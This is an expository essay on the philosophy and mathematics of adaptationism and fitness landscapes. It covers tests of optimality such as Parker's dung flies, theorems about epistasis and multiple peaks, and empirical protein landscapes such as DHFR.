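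Sober, Ned Block and Philip Kitcher were among those who replied that two properties can be distinguished by what they cause, without any need for a mind. The smallest balls would still fall to the bottom if somebody painted them red, and the largest would still get stuck if they were painted green. Similarly, a heart that pumped silently would keep an animal alive, while one that thumped without moving any blood would not. Fodor's answer was that selection acts on actual animals and can't respond to imaginary ones with silent hearts. That is true, but the reply doesn't need it to. The imaginary cases are a way of identifying which property caused the outcome in the actual ones. When a heavy red brick breaks a window, its weight matters and its colour doesn't, although both arrived together. Fodor's argument would leave that difference unexplained too, so it must prove too much.

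He was right that a record of survivors alone can't settle the question, and this is a real difficulty in practice. When they can, biologists get around it by separating the properties by experiment. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tails about half a metre long, and a female who prefers them might be responding to the tail or to the general health of a male who can grow one. In 1982 Malte Andersson reported cutting the tails of some males and gluing the pieces onto others. The males with lengthened tails attracted the most new nests, although the procedure hadn't made them healthier. This shows that females favour long tails now, but it is weaker evidence about why tails first started to get longer.

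### Adaptive storytelling

Tyrannosaurs are extinct, so researchers cannot test what their tiny front legs were for by altering them. A label beside a fibreglass model at the Boston Museum of Science suggested that the legs helped the animal get up. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, objected that this would not explain why they were tiny. The animal's ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. The animal could then have found a use for the reduced legs.

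The title of Gould and Lewontin's paper comes from the cathedral of St Mark's in Venice, where the dome rests on four round arches. Placing a dome on arches this way always leaves tapering triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. Artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were there for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of regularly making this mistake. In their account, biologists split an organism into traits, made up a use for each one, and accepted the use if it sounded plausible. If one story failed, they told another of the same kind.

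One of their examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. He placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. Each returning male attacked the dummy, and to some extent his own mate, most strongly before the eggs were laid. Barash took this to be an adaptation against adultery, since a rival is no threat to a male's paternity once the eggs exist. But the males might simply have recognised the dummy the second time. Barash could have checked by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. When other researchers repeated the work with eastern bluebirds, the males did not attack their mates at all. The researchers gave this result an adaptive explanation too, suggesting that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, so the males had to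 treat their mates better.

Gould and Lewontin listed other explanations that biologists should consider:

- drift can spread a trait without selection, or even against it;
- a trait can come along with something else that selection favoured;
- selection can spread a trait without making its bearers better suited to their environment, and individuals can fit their environment without selection having acted on the difference (corals of identical genotype grow into different shapes in different currents);
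- two populations can solve a problem in different ways because of their histories, with neither solution being better;
- a useful trait can be a secondary use of a part that is there for another reason.

The bluebird example is damning, but it is mostly evidence of a bad habit. The same paper also describes an adaptive story that could be tested. Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that the ridges on our fingertips must protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the openings are on top of the ridges, which Spencer could have seen by looking at a finger.

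Sober argues that a particular adaptive explanation can fail a test even if the claim that "there is some adaptive explanation or other" is very hard to refute. He adds that critics of adaptive explanations have the same problem, because "there is some non-adaptive explanation or other" is no easier to refute. For example, people who say that human language arose as a by-product of abilities that evolved for something else often can't say what that something was.

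### Three kinds of adaptationism

Part of the dispute arises because people use "adaptationism" to mean different things. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) distinguishes empirical, explanatory and methodological versions.

Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection is so powerful and widespread that biologists can largely predict what evolves by considering selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that apparent design is the biggest question in biology and that selection answers it. Methodological adaptationism is only advice to start an investigation by looking for adaptation and good design.

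Each form of adaptationism can be true without the others. Selection could account for 1% of genetic change and still be the only explanation of eyes, which would satisfy an explanatory adaptationist. Godfrey-Smith thinks Richard Dawkins often holds this combination of views, and that this is why he is so untroubled by evidence that most molecular change is random. But Godfrey-Smith doubts that biology itself can settle which question is biggest. Motoo Kimura, who developed the theory that most molecular change is neutral, thought the theory was worth having if it was true, whether or not it had anything to do with adaptation.

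Some replies to Gould and Lewontin defend adaptationism only as a method. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that every advance in physiology had come from asking what an organ is for. That is an exaggeration, but the question does have a good track record. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, says that complaining about untested alternatives "mistakes adaptationism for a hypothesis when it is actually a research method". He thinks a large mismatch between prediction and organism usually means that biologists have missed something about the organism's biology.

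This is a good defence of the method. But if biologists revise a model after every mismatch until it fits, the eventual fit is little evidence that organisms are optimal, because the biologists would not have accepted any other result. Finding out whether *empirical* adaptationism is true requires a test that it could fail.

### Orzack and Sober's test

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed a test of adaptationism in 1994. They distinguish three claims about a trait: that selection played some part in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than any alternative that was actually available. Almost everyone accepts the first claim for almost every visible trait, so the dispute is about the third.

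The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes the procedure, which comes to this:

1. Build a "censored" model of the trait, in which selection is the only evolutionary force, and derive a number from it.
2. Build an "uncensored" model that adds other factors, such as drift or the way the trait is inherited.
3. Compare both with measurements. A rough agreement, such as both numbers being "high", is not enough.
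4. Check whether individuals within the population fit the prediction equally well.
5. Count the trait as a success for adaptationism if the censored model fits and the added factors bring little improvement.
6. Repeat for many traits, and see how often adaptationism succeeds.

The fourth step matters because averages can mislead. If a model predicts that each animal will feed for 40 minutes, but half feed for 20 and half for 60, the average matches the prediction even though the model is wrong about every animal.

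The fifth step needs some care as well. Sober illustrates the two models with the equations

y = ax (selection only)

y = bx + cw + dz (selection and two other factors)

where y is the trait, x stands for selection, and w and z stand for the other factors. Setting c and d to zero turns the second equation into the first, so the second can never fit the data worse. It will nearly always fit a little better, if only by matching noise. The question is whether the improvement is worth the extra parameters. One common rule, the Akaike information criterion, accepts an extra parameter only if it raises the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data by more than 1.

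Constraints do not automatically count against the censored model. Longer leg bones make an animal faster but break more easily. If bones that are both long and strong are not available, selection can still produce the best available combination of length and strength. A pattern of inheritance that stops the best available type from taking over, for instance, would count against the model.

Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that the test is biased. If the selection-only model fits, the test favours adaptationism, even if a model containing only drift or only a constraint would have fitted equally well. They also argued that an optimality model is unsuited to testing whether selection was important, because that is a separate question from whether the trait is optimal.

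The human sex ratio shows why the charge of bias is serious. R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why parents should invest equally in sons and daughters. If males are scarce, the average son has more children than the average daughter, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren, until males are no longer scarce. This predicts roughly equal numbers of males and females. But half of a man's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, which predicts the same ratio without any selection on it, so the observed ratio fits both single-factor models.

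Godfrey-Smith proposes comparing models of similar complexity, each concentrating on one kind of factor. Orzack and Sober had already said that when models fit the data equally well, further evidence is needed, and for sex ratios there is some. Fisher's model predicts that slightly more boys than girls will be conceived, because boys die more often, and that the numbers will even out by the end of parental care. W. D. Hamilton extended the theory to species whose offspring mate with one another where they grew up. In the simplest version, if *n* mothers lay eggs in the same place, the best share of sons is (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is 25% for two mothers, 37.5% for four and close to 50% for many. Many parasitic wasps do produce a larger share of sons when more mothers are present, which we would have no reason to expect if chromosomes determined sex at random with fixed odds.

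By about 2010, Orzack and Sober's search of the literature had found only four published analyses with all the measurements the test requires. So both the claim that most traits are locally optimal and its denial were still conjectures.

### How long a dung fly should mate

Geoff Parker's 1970s work on yellow dung flies illustrates an optimality model. Males wait around fresh cowpats for females who come to lay eggs. When a male mates with a female who has already mated, his sperm displace the earlier male's, and the longer they mate, the more of her eggs he fertilises. But each extra minute gains him fewer eggs than the last, and he could spend that time looking for another female.

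Parker measured the gains by mating females to one normal male and one that he had sterilised with radiation, and counting how many eggs hatched. Suppose a male fertilises a share G(t) of the eggs by mating for t minutes, and spends S minutes per female on searching and on guarding her while she lays. If selection favours males who fertilise the most eggs per minute, the best t is the one that maximises

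G(t) / (S + t)

At the maximum, the gain from one more minute equals the average gain per minute over the whole cycle. Before that point, a male gains more by staying than by leaving. In Parker's flies, S was about 156 minutes. The model predicted a mating time of about 41 minutes, and the observed average was about 36.

Is a gap of five minutes large or small? A simplified curve gives some idea. Suppose that G(t) = 1 − e^(−*k*t), with *k* = 0.0635, which puts the optimum at 41 minutes. (Parker's measured curve had a different shape, so the numbers below are only illustrative.)

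| Mating time (minutes) | Share of eggs fertilised | Clutches' worth of eggs per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 2.45 |
| 36 | 90% | 2.81 |
| 41 | 93% | 2.82 |
| 60 | 98% | 2.72 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 2.34 |

A male who leaves at 36 minutes loses only about 0.5% of his success, so a 12% error in the predicted mating time makes little difference to fitness. The error still counts somewhat against the model, because in a large population selection can act on a difference of 0.5% over enough generations. A good next test would be to change a condition such as S and see whether the flies' mating time changes as predicted. On this curve, halving S to 78 minutes lowers the best mating time to about 33 minutes.

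The mismatch might mean that the model left out some biology. The model treated all males alike, and later work by Parker and Leigh Simmons found that larger males displace sperm faster and mate for a shorter time, as a model that includes body size predicts. The mismatch might also mean that something prevented the best available timing from evolving, or that the environment had changed faster than the flies evolved. We can't tell which from the mismatch alone. It wouldn't show that mating time has no function or that selection had little effect on it, since a trait can be the product of strong selection and still miss the optimum.

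Even a perfect match would not have proved the model right, because another model might have predicted 36 minutes for a different reason. If a biologist had to try twenty models to find one that fitted, the fit would be weak evidence for that model. Parker's result is persuasive mainly because he measured the fertilisation curve and the search time separately, instead of choosing values that produced the right answer.

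## Fitness landscapes and local peaks

Orzack and Sober's test checks whether a trait is locally optimal, and Birch's account of purpose refers to a peak on a fitness landscape. Both ideas mean little without a definition of which alternatives count as nearby.

A fitness landscape consists of a set of genotypes, the fitness of each one in a given environment, and a rule for which genotypes are neighbours, meaning one mutation apart. A local peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, and the global peak is the fittest genotype in the set.

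In the simplest landscapes, a genotype is a string of L sites, or loci, each with two possible states, or alleles. There are 2^L genotypes, each with L neighbours, so five loci give 32 genotypes with five neighbours each. DNA has four letters, so a gene 900 letters long has 2,700 neighbours in a space of about 10^542 genotypes.

Whether a protein is a local peak depends on which variants count as its neighbours. A biologist might describe a protein as a string of amino acids and count replacing any one of them as a single step. But the DNA for methionine is ATG and the DNA for tryptophan is TGG, so changing one amino acid into the other takes two mutations. A protein that could be improved only by that replacement is a local peak if steps are changes to single DNA letters, but not if they are changes to single amino acids. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape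 navigation*, warn that ignoring the genetic code can make the highest peak look easier to reach than it is.

### Two mutations that only work together

Suppose that two loci have the old alleles a and b, and that mutation can change them to A and B.

| Genotype | Fitness | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | Ab, aB |
| Ab | 0.95 | ab, AB |
| aB | 0.97 | ab, AB |
| AB | 1.10 | Ab, aB |

The genotype ab is a local peak, because both of its neighbours are less fit. AB is also a local peak, and the higher of the two. The two shortest routes from ab to AB go through Ab and aB, and both begin with a harmful mutation. If a few aB individuals appear in a large population of ab, the ratio of aB to ab shrinks by 3% per generation and halves about every 23 generations. The 10% advantage of AB doesn't help the aB individuals, because no AB individual exists yet.

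If a double mutation counted as one step, ab would not be a peak. Double mutations happen, but if each mutation has a one-in-100-million chance per birth and the two occur independently, both will arise in the same birth only once in 10^16 births on average.

Epistasis occurs when a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Here A alone lowers fitness by 0.05 and B alone lowers it by 0.03, so if the effects added up, AB would have a fitness of 0.92. Its actual fitness is 1.10, and the difference of 0.18 measures the epistasis. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) points out that this measure depends on how we define "no interaction", and some biologists multiply effects instead of adding them. The number of peaks doesn't depend on that choice, because it depends only on how the genotypes rank in fitness.

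For the same reason, what matters most is whether epistasis changes the *sign* of a mutation's effect. Sign epistasis occurs when a mutation helps in some genotypes and harms in others. It is reciprocal when each of two mutations changes the sign of the other's effect, as in the last row here:

| Type of epistasis | ab | Ab | aB | AB | Uphill two-step routes from ab to AB | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
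| None | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 2 | 1 |
| Size only | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 2 | 1 |
| Sign, for A only | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal sign | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0 | 2 |

In the third row, A is harmful unless B is already present, but a lineage can still reach AB by acquiring B first. Without any sign epistasis, a lineage five mutations from the peak could acquire them in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and every step would raise fitness.

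### When a landscape has several peaks

Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, showed that larger landscapes also need reciprocal sign epistasis to have more than one peak. The argument resembles looking for the best mountain pass:

1. Take two peaks and consider every chain of single mutations that connects them. Choose a chain whose lowest point is as high as possible.
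2. The genotypes just before and just after that lowest point are both fitter than it is, and they differ from each other at two loci.
3. There is exactly one other way to get from one to the other in two mutations, through a different intermediate.
4. If that intermediate were fitter than the lowest point, the chain could go through it instead and would have a higher low point, which contradicts the choice in step 1.
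5. So both intermediates are less fit than the genotypes on either side, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

If a chain reaches the same low point twice, the rerouting has to be repeated. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) extended the result in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, showing that a landscape with *n* peaks contains at least *n* − 1 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis.

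The converse is false. Suppose the example has a third locus, with alleles c and C, and the fitnesses in the first table apply to individuals with c. In individuals with C, ab has a fitness of 1.02, Ab 1.05, aB 1.04 and AB 1.12. A lineage that starts at abc can gain C, then A, then B, with its fitness rising at every step. A and B still conflict in individuals with c, but the landscape has only one peak, ABC. A biologist who studied only the first two loci would correctly find two peaks among the four genotypes, but might wrongly conclude that the lineage was stuck.

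Poelwijk and colleagues argued that no condition on local interactions could guarantee several peaks. But in 2013 Kristina Crona and colleagues showed that reciprocal sign epistasis guarantees at least two peaks if the landscape contains no other sign epistasis. Srivastava and colleagues report that nobody has found a general condition that guarantees more than two.

The 2011 theorem also assumes that no mutation is neutral, so each one must change fitness. Suppose that fitness is 1.00 with none of three mutations, 0.95 with any one or two of them, and 1.10 with all three. This landscape has two peaks, yet no pair of mutations shows reciprocal sign epistasis, because the first mutation acquired is harmful, the second is neutral and the third is beneficial. *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations* proves that a weaker version of the theorem still holds,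 in which groups of mutations count as single units. In the example above, one mutation is harmful alone, the other two are harmful as a pair, and all three together are beneficial.

### Adaptive walks

An adaptive walk is a sequence of single mutations, each of which raises fitness. It is a simplified model of how a population moves across a fitness landscape, and it relies on two assumptions. Selection must be strong enough compared with drift that harmful and neutral mutations never spread through the whole population. Mutation must be rare enough that one useful mutation spreads through the whole population before the next becomes established, so nearly all individuals have the same genotype most of the time. This spread can take hundreds of generations, so successful mutations would have to arise much further apart than that. The usual model also leaves out sex, which can combine mutations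 that arose in different individuals.

Versions of the model differ in how they determine which fitter neighbour the population moves to. A greedy walk always moves to the fittest one, while a random walk gives them equal chances. Haldane's formula for a new mutation's chance of escaping early loss suggests a more realistic rule, in which the chance of each move is proportional to its fitness advantage. In the original example, a population starting at Ab gains 0.05 by moving to ab and 0.15 by moving to AB. A greedy walk therefore always ends at AB, a random walk does so half the time, and a proportional walk about three-quarters of the time.

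Every adaptive walk on a finite landscape ends at a local peak, because each step raises fitness, so no genotype can repeat. The rules don't require that peak to be high, and a walk starting at ab can't take a first step. Real populations sometimes break these assumptions, which is one way they can leave a peak.

### Random landscapes

How many peaks should we expect when there are more than a few loci? The House of Cards model gives an answer for a landscape with no structure at all, where each genotype's fitness is an independent random draw from the same distribution. A genotype and its L neighbours then have L + 1 random fitnesses, and each of the L + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest. So any given genotype has a 1/(L + 1) chance of being a peak, and the expected number of peaks is

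2^L / (L + 1)

With ten loci, this comes to about 93 peaks among 1,024 genotypes. Pahujani and Krug's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about six, so nearly all such landscapes have between 75 and 111 peaks. Two neighbours can't both be peaks, so a landscape of this size can have at most 512.

The model is useful as an extreme case but describes organisms poorly. If it were true, a healthy wolf's genome with one mutation would be no more likely to produce a healthy animal than a completely random genome. In more realistic models, similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness.

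Stuart Kauffman's NK model limits how many loci interact. Each of N loci makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own allele and the alleles at K other loci. The model draws this contribution at random for each combination of those K + 1 alleles. With N = 10 and K = 2, a mutation redraws three of the ten contributions on average. When K is 0, each locus has a best allele regardless of the others, so the landscape has one peak. When K is N − 1, every mutation redraws all N contributions, which makes it a House of Cards landscape.

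In between, the number of peaks also depends on which loci interact. The easiest version to calculate splits the loci into separate blocks, with every locus interacting only with the others in its block. Each block is then a small House of Cards landscape, and a genotype is a peak only if every block is at one of its own peaks, so the expected numbers multiply. For ten loci:

| Loci in each block | K | Expected number of peaks |
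|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 28.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 93.1 |

The Rough Mount Fuji model instead adds random bumps to a smooth slope. It picks a reference genotype and sets

fitness = −c × d + random term

where d is the number of loci at which a genotype differs from the reference, and c is the steepness of the slope. With c = 0, only the random term remains, and we are back at the House of Cards. If the random term lies between 0 and 1 and c is more than 1, every step towards the reference raises fitness, so the reference is the only peak.

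In these models, the number of peaks can be a poor measure of how hard the highest one is to reach. Srivastava and colleagues report that in NK landscapes with a fixed K, the chance that any uphill route connects two distant genotypes falls towards zero as loci are added, even when K is small. In Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, by contrast, any slope at all makes the reference genotype reachable with high probability.

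In an NK landscape made of two-locus blocks, the two fittest genotypes in a random block have a one-third chance of differing at both loci. The block then has two peaks, like ab and AB, and a lineage at the lower one is stuck there whatever changes in the other blocks. The chance that every block has only one peak is 13% with five blocks, but less than two in a billion with 50. In a Rough Mount Fuji landscape, a mutation at another locus can open a path off the lower peak, as C did for ab.

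### Wright's picture

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York. Edward East, who had invited him, worried that biologists would not follow the mathematics, so Wright drew diagrams. One set showed genotypes as points in a network, with lines joining those that differed by a single change. Another diagram resembled a contour map, with peaks and valleys but no labels on its axes. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2015) notes that a French engineer, Armand Janet, had drawn a similar surface in 1895, though in his, selection pulled species down into valleys.

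Wright thought that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", and that the real problem was how a species could then reach a higher one. He had described the idea to R. A. Fisher in a letter the year before, but Fisher was unconvinced. He argued that the more dimensions a landscape has, the more conditions a genotype must meet to be a peak, so peaks should be uncommon.

Pahujani and Krug observe that Fisher and Wright were both right in the House of Cards model. The share of genotypes that are peaks is 1/(L + 1), where L is the number of loci. This share shrinks as loci are added, while the number of peaks grows enormously. With 20 loci, fewer than 5% of genotypes are peaks, but there are about 50,000 of them. Which of the two was right about organisms depends on the measured landscapes.

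### Genotypes and populations

Wright's contour map is ambiguous, because a point on it could be a genotype or a whole population. If it is a population, the horizontal axes show how common each allele is, and the height is the population's mean fitness. Suppose that a share p of the population carries A and a share q carries B, that each individual has one copy of each gene, and that sexual reproduction has shuffled the alleles at random. With the fitnesses from the original example, mean fitness is

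w̄ = 1 − 0.05p − 0.03q + 0.18pq

This surface is smooth, unlike the landscape of four separate genotypes. On average, A changes its carrier's fitness by −0.05 + 0.18q, where q is the share of the population with B, so A is harmful when B is rare and useful once q exceeds about 28%. A population in which half the individuals carry A and half carry B will therefore move towards AB, but one made up entirely of ab cannot begin to.

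William Provine, Wright's biographer, called one version of Wright's surface unintelligible and said the two versions were "mathematically wholly incompatible", according to Discover's *Notes on Sewall Wright*. The philosopher and biologist Massimo Pigliucci disagrees that they are incompatible, and thinks it is straightforward to get from genotypes to populations. The formula above does this, but only with the assumption about shuffling. Without sex, a population could be half ab and half AB, with a mean fitness of 1.05, or half Ab and half aB, with a mean fitness of 0.96. The alleles are equally common in both populations, so they would occupy the same point on the map at different heights.

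Later biologists also drew landscapes whose axes are traits, such as body size. Parker's curve for dung flies, which plots success against mating time, is one example. Such a curve can have a single smooth peak even if no sequence of helpful mutations leads to it.

### How the drawing misleads

Wright knew that his map was a drastic simplification. He calculated that 1,000 loci with ten alleles each allow 10^1000 combinations, and that a true picture would need about 9,000 dimensions. He explained in 1988 that he had imagined the genotypes packed side by side, each surrounded by those that differ from it by one gene. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, objects that genotypes can't be packed that way. Each square on a flat grid shares an edge with only four others, but even a five-locus genotype has five neighbours.

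In a drawing of a fitness landscape, we can see at a glance that every direction from a hilltop leads down. But a genotype in Wright's example has 9,000 neighbours, and it is not a peak if even one of them is fitter. In a House of Cards landscape, a genotype that is fitter than four of its neighbours has only about a 1-in-1,800 chance of being fitter than all 9,000.

The drawing also distorts distance. A square grid of 10^1000 points would be 10^500 points wide, yet no two of Wright's genotypes are more than 1,000 mutations apart. A valley that surrounds a hill in the drawing may also have a way round it in a dimension the drawing omits.

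Sergey Gavrilets took this further in the 1990s, using the mathematics physicists use to study how fluids seep through porous rock. In his "holey" landscapes, genotypes of nearly equal fitness form large connected networks, with holes where the unfit genotypes are, so populations can drift a long way without crossing a valley. Pigliucci concludes that peaks and valleys don't exist in spaces with so many dimensions. That is too strong as a general claim, because the number of peaks in a House of Cards landscape increases with the number of loci. Gavrilets's networks depend on many genotypes having almost the same fitness, which a large number of dimensions doesn't guarantee.

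## Whether populations reach the highest peak

An adaptive walk stops, by definition, at the first peak it reaches, but that peak might be nearly as high as the highest one. Real populations might also still be climbing, or have ways off a peak that the model leaves out. People often say, however, that evolution gets stuck on local optima. Kell and Roberts (2026), for example, recently argued in *How far can you go* that because protein landscapes have peaks, populations "become stuck in them". Biologists can now check some of this against measured landscapes.

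### Measured landscapes

In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics related to penicillin. Five mutations together make *E. coli* about 100,000 times more resistant to one of these drugs. The researchers built all 32 combinations of the five and measured the resistance each one gave. As Srivastava and colleagues recount, resistance rose at every step in only 18 of the 120 possible orders of mutation. Epistasis blocked the other 85% of direct routes, but a population could still reach the most resistant version.

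Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) tested far more than thirty-two genotypes in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They studied dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that bacteria need to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine adjacent DNA letters in its gene, grew the resulting *E. coli* together in a low dose of the drug, and counted each variant before and after. These counts gave them the fitness of 261,382 of the 262,144 possible variants.

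About 93% of the variants barely worked. The working ones, together with non-working neighbours, formed a connected landscape of 135,178 genotypes with 514 peaks. Of those peaks, 408 were less fit than the ordinary version of the gene, but 74 were fitter, with at least a hundred times its resistance. Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million adaptive walks from random starting points. Although the 74 high peaks made up 14% of the total, 76.5% of the walks ended on one of them, typically after five or six mutations. In a more realistic simulation, in which different mutants could compete, 73.1% of populations reached one of the high peaks.

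The high peaks are easy to reach partly because they resemble one another. All have one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at position 27 of the enzyme, and the codons for the two differ only in their third base. Nearly half of all genotypes had uphill routes to all 74 high peaks.

A population that reaches a high peak has not necessarily reached the highest one. Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 starting points. On average, 36% of the walks from a given start ended at the most common high peak for that start. No single high peak's share of all the walks can exceed that average, so at most about 36% of the walks reached the highest peak, and probably far fewer.

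How rugged this landscape is depends on which random landscape it is compared with. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) calculates that a completely random landscape would have about 644 peaks, only slightly more than the 514 observed. But it assumes that nearly all working variants have 27 working neighbours. Papkou and colleagues' counts imply an average of about 18, and a variant with fewer working neighbours is more likely to be a peak. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, instead shuffled the measured fitnesses among the working variants and found about 1,487 peaks. By that standard, the real landscape has about a third as many peaks as a random one.

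Li and Zhang made similar comparisons for five other landscapes, most of which use a stand-in for fitness, such as how brightly a protein glows:

| Landscape | Genotypes | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, connected part | 135,000 | 514 | 1,487 |
| Bacterial ribosome-binding sequence | 198,000 | 2,388 | 8,932 |
| Yeast transfer RNA | 4,200 | 85 | 313 |
| Coronavirus spike protein | 33,000 | 135 | 2,042 |
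| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 8,200 | 75 | 589 |
| Streptococcal antibody-binding protein | 149,000 | 182 | 2,012 |

All six have several peaks, but far fewer than chance would produce. Measurement error tends to create false peaks, so the true numbers may be lower.

Li and Zhang simulated walks on each landscape and measured how often they ended in the top 14% of peaks, a cutoff chosen to match the earlier study. The share ranged from 32.4% for the fluorescent protein to 96.9%. It was about 25% on completely random landscapes, so high peaks were not much easier to reach on the fluorescent protein's landscape than on a random one.

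Cauã Westmann and colleagues mapped another difficult case in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (2024). TetR is a protein that switches off a gene by attaching to a short stretch of DNA nearby. Among 17,765 versions of that stretch, they found 2,092 peaks, only 58 of which repressed the gene more strongly than the natural version. About 20% of populations in their simulations reached one of those 58, although they make up under 3% of the peaks. "Navigable" is still a generous word, because most populations ended up with a sequence worse than the natural one.

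### Why a large basin is not enough

A peak's basin is the set of genotypes from which at least one uphill route leads to it. Papkou and colleagues found that higher peaks had larger basins and suggested that this was why so many walks reached them. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports the same pattern, and also that pairs of high peaks shared 36% to 48% of their basins on average. But in Li and Zhang's comparison, the fluorescent protein had the strongest correlation between peak height and basin size, and walks on its landscape reached high peaks least often.

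Basins overlap, so their size can mislead. A walk that could reach a hundred peaks will end on only one of them. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Oros and Krug for large random landscapes with four possible letters at each site, in which the average peak's basin contains about 53% of all genotypes. A random landscape of nine such sites has about 9,400 peaks, so each peak receives on average about one walk in 9,400, however large the basins are. Whether a population reaches a particular peak depends on how many of the uphill steps at each point lead towards it and how likely each step is.

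Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, suggest that ruggedness may make evolution less predictable instead of trapping it. This fits the DHFR landscape reasonably well but TetR's poorly. They also warn that laboratory maps often measure a proxy for fitness under simplified conditions, so a route that is open in the laboratory could be closed in nature.

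All these maps are also tiny. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) collected 155 landscapes in which researchers had tested all the combinations of a chosen set of mutations. Together they cover about 2.2 million variants, fewer than the number of possible DNA sequences 11 letters long.

### Bacteria that settled for less

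In *Adaptation to mutational inactivation of an essential gene*, Rodrigues and Shakhnovich (2019) worked with living bacteria and replaced the same aspartate, at position 27 of DHFR, with glycine, asparagine or phenylalanine. This made the enzyme almost useless, so the bacteria could grow only with a supplement of the substances that DHFR normally helps them make. A robot diluted the cultures into fresh medium and lowered the supplement whenever they grew fast enough. Six cultures of each mutant evolved this way for about 50 days.

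The best solution was to restore the working enzyme, which required changing only one or two DNA letters. No culture did this. Three of the glycine cultures came close by acquiring a different amino acid, cysteine, at position 27. The cysteine version of the enzyme had well under 1% of normal efficiency, but otherwise normal bacteria carrying it grew at 92% of the normal rate without the supplement. Two glycine cultures died out. The last glycine culture and all the asparagine and phenylalanine cultures lost the use of two other genes, *thyA* and *deoB*, which let them live on very little supplement, though they still needed some.

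At the start, at least some of these bacteria could return to the highest peak by a single uphill mutation, so a valley was not what kept them from it. The obstacle was that many different mutations can break a gene but very few can repair one. Suppose that 200 mutations would break *thyA* usefully and one would restore DHFR, and that all 201 are equally likely to arise and spread. The chance that the population breaks *thyA* first is then 200 in 201. Rodrigues and Shakhnovich argue that once *thyA* is broken, the way back to the highest peak is blocked.

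This experiment also shows that a map of one gene can miss changes elsewhere in the genome. In Papkou and colleagues' simulations, most populations reached aspartate or glutamate at position 27, but the simulations didn't include *thyA*, so populations couldn't lose it. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different growing conditions. Still, including the rest of the genome can add ways for populations to stop short of the highest peak, as well as new ways to climb.

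### Crossing a valley by drift

A population can get off a peak if a harmful mutation spreads by chance. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, use a standard formula for the probability that a single new mutation becomes fixed, meaning that it spreads to every member of the population. For organisms with one copy of each gene, it is

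P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where N is the population size and s is the mutation's effect on fitness. For a mutation with a 5% cost, s is −0.05:

| Population size | Chance of fixation, 5% cost | Chance of fixation, no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 4 × 10^−45 | 0.1% |

In a population of 10, drift is so strong that the cost hardly matters. In a population of 1,000, the mutation will effectively never take over. (The formula is an approximation for large populations and small effects. An exact formula for the Moran model, in which individuals die and reproduce one at a time, gives 7.9% for a population of 10.)

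Small populations sometimes explore a landscape better than large ones. Servajean and Bitbol found that in many rugged landscapes with few peaks, the first peak a population reached was highest, on average, at an intermediate population size. Larger populations had higher average fitness in the long run, but reaching it can take an extremely long time if a large population first has to cross a valley.

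Sewall Wright proposed a way for a species to get the benefits of both small and large populations. In his shifting balance theory, a species consists of many small groups that exchange few members. Drift carries one group across a valley, and selection then takes it up the higher peak. Finally, its members spread to the other groups and bring them to the same peak.

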